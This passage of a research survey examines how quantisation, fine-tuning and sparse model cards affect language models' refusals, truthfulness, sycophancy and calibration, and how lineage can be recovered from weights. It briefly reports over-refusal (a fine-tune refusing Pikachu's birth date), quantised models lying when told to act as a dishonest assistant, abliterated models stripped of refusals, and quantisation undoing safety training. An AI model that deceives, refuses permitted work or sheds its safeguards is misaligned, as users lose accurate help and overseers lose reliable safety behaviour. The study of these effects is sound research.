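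One very fragile model, Llama-3.2-1B, lowers the average. Without it, agreement with the best sample text rises to 94%, which means that Llama-3.2-1B agreed with its original only about 24% of the time on a question with two options. This model also lost the most refusals with AWQ and GPTQ in Kadadekar's test, which makes it more likely that the loss was partly real and not only a result of different software.

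None of the sample texts was best for everything. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the version made with questions on which the model was nearly undecided gave the same answer as the original 82% of the time, compared with 86% for NF4, a 4-bit format that uses no sample text. Of the 198 GGUF files that Liu and Tsai examined, 62 recorded the use of sample text.

### Truthfulness and sycophancy

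Quantising a model to 4 bits mostly preserves its truthfulness. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to label statements as true or false and also tested some of them on TruthfulQA. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. The two 2-bit versions use different settings of the same quantisation method.

| Version | Plain facts | Facts with "not" | Common claims | TruthfulQA |
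|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 97.2% | 93.2% | 77.0% | 38.6% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 95.1% | 91.8% | 76.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 96.8% | 93.4% | 74.9% | 36.3% |
| 2 bits, first setting | 85.1% | 92.0% | 75.9% | 31.9% |
| 2 bits, second setting | 68.5% | 49.4% | 73.2% | 30.6% |

Extreme rounding hurt large models less. Llama-3.1-70B lost less than a point on plain facts at 2 bits and about 4 points on common claims. But even 4-bit quantisation can hurt some combinations of model and method. Qwen2.5-14B's score on statements that joined two facts with "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but rose slightly with GPTQ.

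Fu and colleagues also found that quantised models often gave false answers when told to be a dishonest assistant, even though their internal activity still separated true statements from false ones. This is the closest available evidence on sycophancy, but it is only loosely related. These models were following an instruction to lie, whereas sycophancy means giving a false answer to please a user who wants a correct one.

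Nobody seems to have tested directly whether quantisation makes a model give in to mistaken users more often. Quantisation should flip near-ties between keeping and abandoning an answer, just as it flips near-ties between refusing and complying, but that doesn't predict whether the model will give in more or less often overall.

### Calibration

Quantisation to 4 bits makes calibration slightly worse on average. Yang and colleagues compared quantised versions of their eight models with the 16-bit originals on nine tests, making 72 comparisons per method. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 58% to 74% of the comparisons, depending on the method and sample text. If quantisation had no effect, we would expect it to rise in about half.

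For the four quantisation methods with published averages, average expected calibration error (ECE) changed by only −0.009 to +0.015, depending on the group of tests. Instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 0.131 in the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, so nearly all of a quantised chat model's overconfidence was present before quantisation.

Confidence also became a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. The table gives average confidence on six of the multiple-choice tests.

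| Version | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 84.2% | 70.7% | 13.5 points |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 83.5% | 71.0% | 12.5 points |
| 4 bits, GPTQ with random questions | 80.6% | 68.2% | 12.5 points |

The gap shrank by about a point with both methods. GPTQ lowered confidence on both right and wrong answers, which can reduce ECE in an overconfident model even as its confidence becomes less informative. If a program passes every answer below 80% confidence to a person, GPTQ's small drop in confidence could push right answers near the cut-off below it, leaving the person many more to check.

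### Compared with fine-tuning

In Al Hakim and colleagues' multilingual test, the 4-bit methods lowered safety by at most 4.6 points for 7B and 8B models answering in English. As described earlier, training on three harmless tasks raised harmful compliance by 28 points in Llama-3-8B and 6 in Gemma-2-9B. The tests differ, but the contrast for Llama is too large for that alone to explain. If two 4-bit fine-tunes of this size differ by 20 points, training is a more likely cause than quantisation.

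Quantisation can affect safety as much as fine-tuning, or more, when the model is very small or is stored at very few bits. Llama-3.2-1B lost more refusals when quantised with AWQ or GPTQ than any of its public fine-tunes lost in safety in the 2026 audit, though the software may have caused part of the drop in refusals. A Q2_K file can change refusals as much as an ordinary fine-tune does.

### Repairing refusals while quantising

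A developer who has to quantise a fine-tune anyway can use that step to restore refusals. *Q-realign* (2026) reports doing this for a fine-tuned 7B model in under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Chen and colleagues instead repair a model after quantisation. They use DPO to train it to prefer the 16-bit model's answers over the quantised model's, and change only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. This cut harmful compliance to 1.8% at 4 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits.

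Al Hakim and colleagues keep the weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits. In their main experiments they protect 60% of the weights, which brings the average to about 11 bits per weight and loses much of the memory saving. Llama's rate of safe answers in Arabic rose to 89.1%, compared with 31.9% for the original model. Protecting weights should only restore the original behaviour, so a gain this large needs another explanation. Testing for over-refusal would be a good first step.

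### The tested model may not be the one people run

A fine-tune can exist in three versions that behave differently. Suppose a developer uses QLoRA on a parent quantised to 4 bits. In the earlier example, the parent's second weight is −0.31, but training uses the quantised value, −0.30. If training adds 0.04, that weight becomes −0.26 in the model the developer trained.

The developer then merges the added weights into the original 16-bit parent, which gives −0.27, and publishes scores for that version. Someone else quantises it for home use with a scale of 0.1, and −0.27 becomes −0.30. The quantised parent had the same weight, so the training has had no effect on it. Rounding can also enlarge a change. If training adds 0.02 to the fourth weight, it becomes 0.06, which rounds to 0.1 instead of 0, so the change is five times as large after quantisation.

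Over billions of weights, many of these rounding errors cancel out, and most fine-tunes survive quantisation, but small changes to the weights may be lost. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* cites a finding that quantised models could recover up to 83% of sensitive information that further training had supposedly removed. Quantisation could undo a light round of safety training in the same way.

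*Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) followed this sequence with a model for river-engineering standards. The team trained the model with QLoRA, merged the result into a 16-bit model of 15.3 gigabytes, converted that to a Q4_K_M file of 4.7 gigabytes, and ran it in Ollama. The same team controlled every step and could test the final file, whereas on Hugging Face the person who quantises a model often doesn't know the person who trained it. A 16-bit score is probably a fair guide to an 8-bit copy. At 4 bits or fewer, someone who depends on the model's refusals should test the exact file they plan to run, in the language they plan to use.

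## What do model cards leave out, and what does that prevent anyone from concluding?

Most model cards don't list the training data, and almost none include the training runs the developer discarded. Anyone can still download a fine-tune and measure how often it refuses requests or gives in to users. But comparing public models can't show which training choices caused the differences, because so few cards record those choices.

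### A census of small fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi chose the models for their 2026 audit from a census they made that January. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and a 1.5B model from DeepSeek. A keyword filter kept the 1,298 model cards with words about fine-tuning or safety, such as "lora", "dpo" or "refusal". They then used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer four yes-or-no questions about what each of these cards explicitly documented.

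| Documented on the card | Cards | Share of all 2,688 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,067 | 39.7% |
| Training method | 1,060 | 39.4% |
| Training dataset | 362 | 13.5% |
| Safety | 147 | 5.5% |
| All four | 65 | 2.4% |

These counts could be wrong in either direction. The filter marks a card as undocumented if it contains none of the filter's keywords, even if the card names a dataset. The judge is a fairly small model, and it may have counted a dataset's name alone as documentation.

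Larger models had somewhat better cards. Among 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, 24% of cards named the dataset and 6% answered all four questions.

The safety question also covers any safety-related intent, including the intent to remove refusals, so the audit counts the abliterated Llama model's card as having a safety note. Of the 11 small fine-tunes in the audit, the six with safety notes were on average as safe as their instruct models, while the five without notes lost an average of 3.7 points. But without Qwen3-1.7B-FC, the model that refused to give Pikachu's date of birth, the models with safety notes also lost 3.7 points on average.

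### Settings, but only one run

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues surveyed the model cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. They took the 100 most downloaded models and a random 200 from the next 4,900. Four models had no card, so the percentages are based on the other 296.

| Included on the card | Random sample | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 65% | 34% |
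| Fixed random seed | 56% | 22% |
| Evaluation scores | 73% | 49% |
| Results from more than one training run | 1.5% | 0% |
| How often training runs fail | 0% | 0% |

The 65% figure is due in large part to a template that Hugging Face's training program fills in automatically with the settings, seed and score of one run. Half of the cards in the random sample use it. Cards for the most downloaded models list settings less often, partly because many of those models are reward models and other specialised tools with their own card formats.

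When a model card gives the learning rate and seed but not the training data, readers can't reproduce the model or tell whether its behaviour came from the settings or the examples.

### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys of safety information on model cards report very different results, mainly because they count different things. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and counted 75.2% as having safety-specific fields. They searched for keywords based on a US government list of AI risks, but some of these are very common words. For example, "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and "environment" counts towards environmental impact. A card that praised a model's coding capabilities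 and explained how to set up a software environment would match three risk categories without mentioning safety.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 model cards by whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. About 65% at least mentioned safety evaluation, but often superficially.

| Survey | Models | What counted as safety information | Share |
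|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | Safety-specific fields, judged by keywords | 75.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of various types | At least a mention of safety evaluation | about 65% |
| Han and Takahashi | 2,688 small fine-tunes | Explicit safety intent or measures | 5.5% |

The populations also differ, because the 500 most downloaded models include many from Meta, Google and other large companies, whose cards tend to be more complete. The census is much closer to the population of community fine-tunes.

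*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found the same gap between heading and content in 378 cards from July 2022. Of these, 57.7% had a section on training data, but about half of those sections were empty. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found training dataset information for 15.6% of 52,227 language models, close to the 13.5% in the 2026 census.

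### An unnamed teacher can look like an effect of the method

Suppose a researcher tests 100 fine-tunes of one base model, 60 trained with SFT and 40 with DPO, and that the teacher model affects sycophancy but the training method doesn't. Models trained on teacher A's answers give up 30% of their correct answers when challenged, and those trained on teacher B's give up 10%.

| Method | Trained on teacher A | Trained on teacher B | Average rate of giving way |
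|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12 models at 30% | 48 models at 10% | 14% |
| DPO | 32 models at 30% | 8 models at 10% | 26% |

The DPO models look almost twice as sycophantic only because more of them share teacher A. If the cards named the teachers, the researcher could compare models within each column and see no difference, but without the names the researcher can see only the last column.

Testing more models in the same proportions would make the researcher more confident in a false conclusion, because the gap would still be 12 points but the error bars would be narrower. The same imbalance could also hide a benefit. If DPO lowered the rate by 5 points with either teacher, the DPO models would average 21% and still look worse than the SFT models.

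This is a realistic worry because many developers download the same free preference datasets and, as an earlier section showed, the choice of teacher can change sycophancy a lot. If every DPO model in the example had used teacher A, readers couldn't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the teacher even with perfect cards, because they would have no DPO model that used a different teacher to compare.

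Chae and colleagues call undisclosed teacher models a "hidden heritage problem". A dataset's name sometimes hints at the teacher. Sushi-Coder's card lists a dataset with "claude-4.5-opus" in its name, which suggests that Anthropic's model wrote the answers. But another audited model's card lists only "sft-harm-data", and readers can't tell from that name who wrote the answers or that many of them are apparently refusals.

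### Missing parents

Nobody can tell whether training made a model better or worse without knowing which model it started from. For example, Qwen2.5-7B has an expected calibration error of 0.06 on MMLU-Pro, while its instruct version has an error of 0.45. If a fine-tune has an error of 0.30, its training made calibration much worse if it started from the base model, but improved it substantially if it started from the instruct version.

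According to earlier work cited by *modelDNA*, more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. The text of a card often doesn't identify the parent either. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the cards of 2,055 derived models, excluding the structured field for the parent, for the names of other models and found the correct parent in 54.3% of cases. The search looked for exact model identifiers, so it would have missed a card that described the parent loosely.

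Model cards also often omit how a model was derived from its parent. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half had no entry for the method, such as fine-tuning or merging. They trained a classifier to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of traceable chains of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788. Many merges that had looked like single steps turned out to belong to longer chains, and fine-tuning turned out to be heavily under-reported. Because the new links are predictions, any one of them could be wrong.

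A model's name may not identify a single set of weights. The 2024 study of 52,227 models found that 41% of changes to weight files weren't reflected in the model's name or documentation. A published safety score can therefore refer to weights that the developer has since replaced.

### Runs that nobody sees

A developer who trains a model several times with the same recipe and publishes only the best run makes the recipe look better than it typically performs. Choi and colleagues found this kind of choice disclosed in only two of the cards they read, where both developers said they had released the best of three seeds. In another card, the developer reported discarding a run with a different learning rate because it had collapsed to chance level.

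The effect on honesty or safety depends on how the developer picked the run. If scores are normally distributed, the expected shift in a trait is

$$\text{shift} = \rho\,\sigma\,e_k$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the trait between runs, $\rho$ is the correlation between the trait and the score used to choose the run, and $e_k$ is how far the best of $k$ runs lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.85 for three runs and 1.54 for ten.

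With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, picking the safest of three runs makes a recipe look 2.1 points safer than its average run, and picking the safest of ten adds 3.8 points. Most developers probably choose by task performance instead. If task performance is unrelated to refusal, $\rho$ is zero and the choice doesn't affect average safety. But if the run that performs best at coding tends to be the one that moved furthest from its parent, $\rho$ could be negative, and the published model would tend to be less safe than a typical run. An outsider can't tell which case applies without the discarded runs.

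### The documented models may be unusual

Researchers who need to know how a model was trained can study only the few models with good cards, and these may not resemble the rest. Chae and colleagues found that the number of safety keywords on a card depended on who developed the model and was almost unrelated to the model's popularity. Laufer and colleagues found that cards get shorter and rely more on templates as models get further from the base model. The fine-tunes that are many steps removed, where training records would help most, are therefore likely to have the worst cards.

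It is impossible to tell how common a method is from the 65 fully documented models in the census. Suppose 13 of them, or 20%, used DPO. The true share of the whole census would be 0.5% if none of the other 2,623 models used it, and 98% if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the undocumented models.

Gaps in model cards limit what anyone can learn about training recipes more than what they can learn about behaviour. A team could test a random sample of all 2,688 models without reading the cards and get a fair estimate of how much the models differ in refusal, but the results wouldn't explain why they differ.

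### How thinly 65 models spread

Even if the 65 models were typical, there would be too few of them. A researcher might sort them by five types of training data (such as chat, programming, function calling, role-play and safety) and three methods (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), then add other factors one at a time.

| Factors | Combinations | Documented models per combination |
|---|---|---|
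| Data type and method | 15 | 4.3 |
| Plus four lineages | 60 | 1.1 |
| Plus five possible teachers | 300 | 0.2 |
| Plus merged or not, and three levels of quantisation | 1,800 | 0.04 |

The models would actually be spread less evenly than this. Most of the audited cards that name a method list SFT, so many of the DPO and reinforcement learning combinations would be empty. The lineages are uneven too. Of the 65 documented models, 24 descend from Llama, 26 from Qwen, 8 from Gemma and 7 from DeepSeek's model. The last row understates the problem because the census collected only fine-tunes and adapters. It included none of the 51 merges and 511 quantised copies that Hugging Face listed directly under the same four models.

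The effects of data type, method and lineage don't seem to be additive. Preference training, for example, raised sycophancy in one lineage and lowered it in another, and the same harmless data did far more damage to some models than to others. If each factor did add or subtract a fixed amount, a regression would need to estimate only ten numbers, and 65 models could be enough even without a model in every combination. Even then, the regression couldn't estimate the effect of merging or quantisation, because these models don't vary in either, and it would give the wrong answer if an unrecorded factor, such as how the developer picked the run, varied with the method.

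### What the weights can reveal

Some of the information missing from model cards can be recovered from the models themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model remains very similar to its parent. *modelDNA* measures this similarity on a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

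The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model file, always from the same positions, and compares several kinds of measurements with a library of known base models. In a test on 13 models whose makers had documented their origins, it identified the correct parent from eight candidates every time. It also never reported a relationship in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

It can sometimes recover the proportions of a merge as well. Take the earlier example of a merge that averaged fine-tunes A and B, with three weights each. Subtracting the parent's weights from the merge and from both fine-tunes gives

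$$(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.2) = a\,(0.8,\ 0.1,\ {-0.2}) + b\,({-0.4},\ 0.1,\ 0.6)$$

The only solution is $a = b = 0.5$, so someone who has all four models can work out that the merge used equal shares. With real models, *modelDNA* finds the best fit over about half a million sampled weights of each type. For Monarch-7B, whose maker published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29.

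This works only if the candidates include the model's actual parents. When the test for a descendant of Monarch-7B included a grandparent but not Monarch-7B itself, the fit gave the grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflected distant ancestry rather than the recipe used to make the model. The tool also can't always distinguish a very light fine-tune from a quantised copy, because both change the weights by similarly small amounts.

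A dishonest uploader could hide a model's origin by reordering its internal units, which moves the weights to different positions without changing the model's behaviour. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) get around this by multiplying together the weight tables that lead into and out of each layer's internal units, because the product is the same whatever order the units are in. They then remove the part of the product that all trained models of this type share and compare what is left. In tests on small networks, the method perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, even when the weights had been disguised in this way. It also correctly classified ten public models with Llama 2's architecture, three as related and seven as unrelated. The method can't show which of two related models came first.

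Other methods need no access to the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes to rebuild a family tree of models, including which model descends from which, from the probabilities they give to chosen answers. *Stemma* (2026) tests ancestry using only a model's answers to questions.

None of these tests identifies the teacher model, which is the most important omission from model cards. A student model trained on a teacher's answers inherits none of the teacher's weights, so a weight test shows no relation between the two.

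| Question | Can the weights answer it? |
|---|---|
| Are two models related? | Usually |
| Which known model is the parent? | Usually, if it is among the candidates |
| How far did training move the weights? | Yes, if the parent is available |
| What are the proportions of a merge? | Often, if all the ingredients are available |
| Which teacher wrote the training answers? | No |
| Which datasets did the developer mix, and in what proportions? | Not with these methods |
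| How many runs did the developer discard? | No |

The data mixture is hard to recover because the final weights reflect only the total of all the training steps. A weight could have risen by 0.2 through many small steps on one dataset or a few large steps on another. Discarded runs leave no trace because they are separate files that were never released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still treats provenance as an open research area.

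### A study that could separate the causes

The way to find out what causes the differences is to train the models deliberately. A team would start every run from one instruct model, use the same number of prompts and change one thing at a time. A small version might use seven recipes:

| Recipe | Prompts | Training answers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | General chat | Teacher A | SFT |
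| 2 | General chat | Teacher B | SFT |
| 3 | General chat | Teacher C | SFT |
| 4 | Programming | Teacher A | SFT |
| 5 | Role-play | Teacher A | SFT |
| 6 | General chat | Teacher A preferred to B | DPO |
| 7 | General chat | Teacher A preferred to C | DPO |

Recipes 1 to 3 differ only in the teacher, and recipes 1, 4 and 5 differ only in the type of prompt. Switching to DPO changes more than the method, because DPO also needs rejected answers, so the design has two DPO recipes that take their rejected answers from different teachers. If both differ from recipe 1 in the same way, the method is a more likely cause than the rejected answers.

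With five seeds each, this takes 35 training runs. The team could then merge every finished model with its parent and quantise all 70 models to 8 and 4 bits, which gives 210 versions to test without more training. The team should run the same tests of harmful compliance, over-refusal, calibration and sycophancy on each version, with and without a system prompt.

With the spread between runs assumed earlier, five seeds are enough to distinguish two recipes whose averages differ by 3.1 points. But comparing six recipes with the reference makes a false positive more likely, so a safer threshold is about 4.2 points, which most of the large effects in this field would easily exceed.

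This design would miss combinations, such as a teacher that causes problems only with DPO. Covering every combination of three prompt types, three teachers and two methods takes 18 recipes, or 90 runs at five seeds each. The team would also need to repeat the work on a second parent, since lineages respond differently to the same training. Five seeds would often miss a failure that occurs in one of every 20 runs. The study would show what these choices do, but not how often community developers make them, so it would work best alongside a random sample of public models.

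### Recipe cards and safety cards

Choi and colleagues propose that developers add a "recipe card" to the model card. Before training, the developer sets a minimum score and the largest acceptable failure rate. The developer then runs the recipe many times with new seeds and reports every run, including the bad ones. If none of $N$ runs fails, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 90% confidence is

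$$U = 1 - 0.1^{1/N}$$

If a recipe has no failures in 59 runs, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate, $U$, is 3.8%, so the model card can list a failure rate below 10%. One example recipe failed in 3 of 59 runs. Its observed failure rate is only 5%, but $U$ is 11.0%, so its card has to list the result as "not established".

Recipe cards would deal with discarded runs directly, but they are expensive. The recommended 59 runs cost 59 times as much as one, which is manageable for small classifiers but not for a hobbyist who can barely afford to train a chat model once. A card's claim also doesn't carry over to new data. One recipe that never failed in 59 runs on one task failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data. And because the developer writes the card, an outsider can't be sure that it includes every run.

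Developers of community models could get most of the benefit without any extra training by listing the runs they had already made and explaining how they chose the published one. Hugging Face could add both items to the automatic template that half of the sampled cards already use.

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that addresses the teacher problem. Developers would use it to report the new model's exact parent, any merging, and every model that influenced it through outputs or feedback. They would also report what share of the training data came from those models, which alignment stages they used, and how the new model responds to harmful requests and jailbreaks. A separate section for test results is optional, because the template prioritizes a model's origins over its scores.

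The template leaves out how many runs the developer made, and its behaviour checklist has no entry for over-refusal, sycophancy or calibration, so a model that refuses everything could do very well on it. It also seems optimistic to expect developers to fill in eight sections when seven in eight don't name their dataset. A shorter form might work better, with only these items: the exact parent, the dataset and its version, who or what wrote the answers, the method and settings, and the number of runs.

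### What EU law asks of people who modify models

European law doesn't require most community developers to publish this information. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to businesses that build on them. Chae and colleagues explain that models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than $10^{25}$ operations. So even a community developer who counted as the provider of a new general-purpose model could usually avoid this duty by choosing such a licence and publishing the weights with basic information about the architecture and use.

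Stricter rules apply when a model becomes part of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants. The provider must then state what accuracy users can expect. Choi and colleagues note that a 2026 amendment postponed this duty until at least December 2027. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Where relevant, the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failures. Retraining doesn't count as a substantial modification if the original provider planned for it in the initial assessment.

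The Act doesn't specify how to measure the expected accuracy. Choi and colleagues argue that when a provider keeps retraining a system, the accuracy figure should describe the training recipe, because one checkpoint's score doesn't predict the next one's. This is their interpretation of the law, which doesn't explicitly require anyone to report how often training fails.
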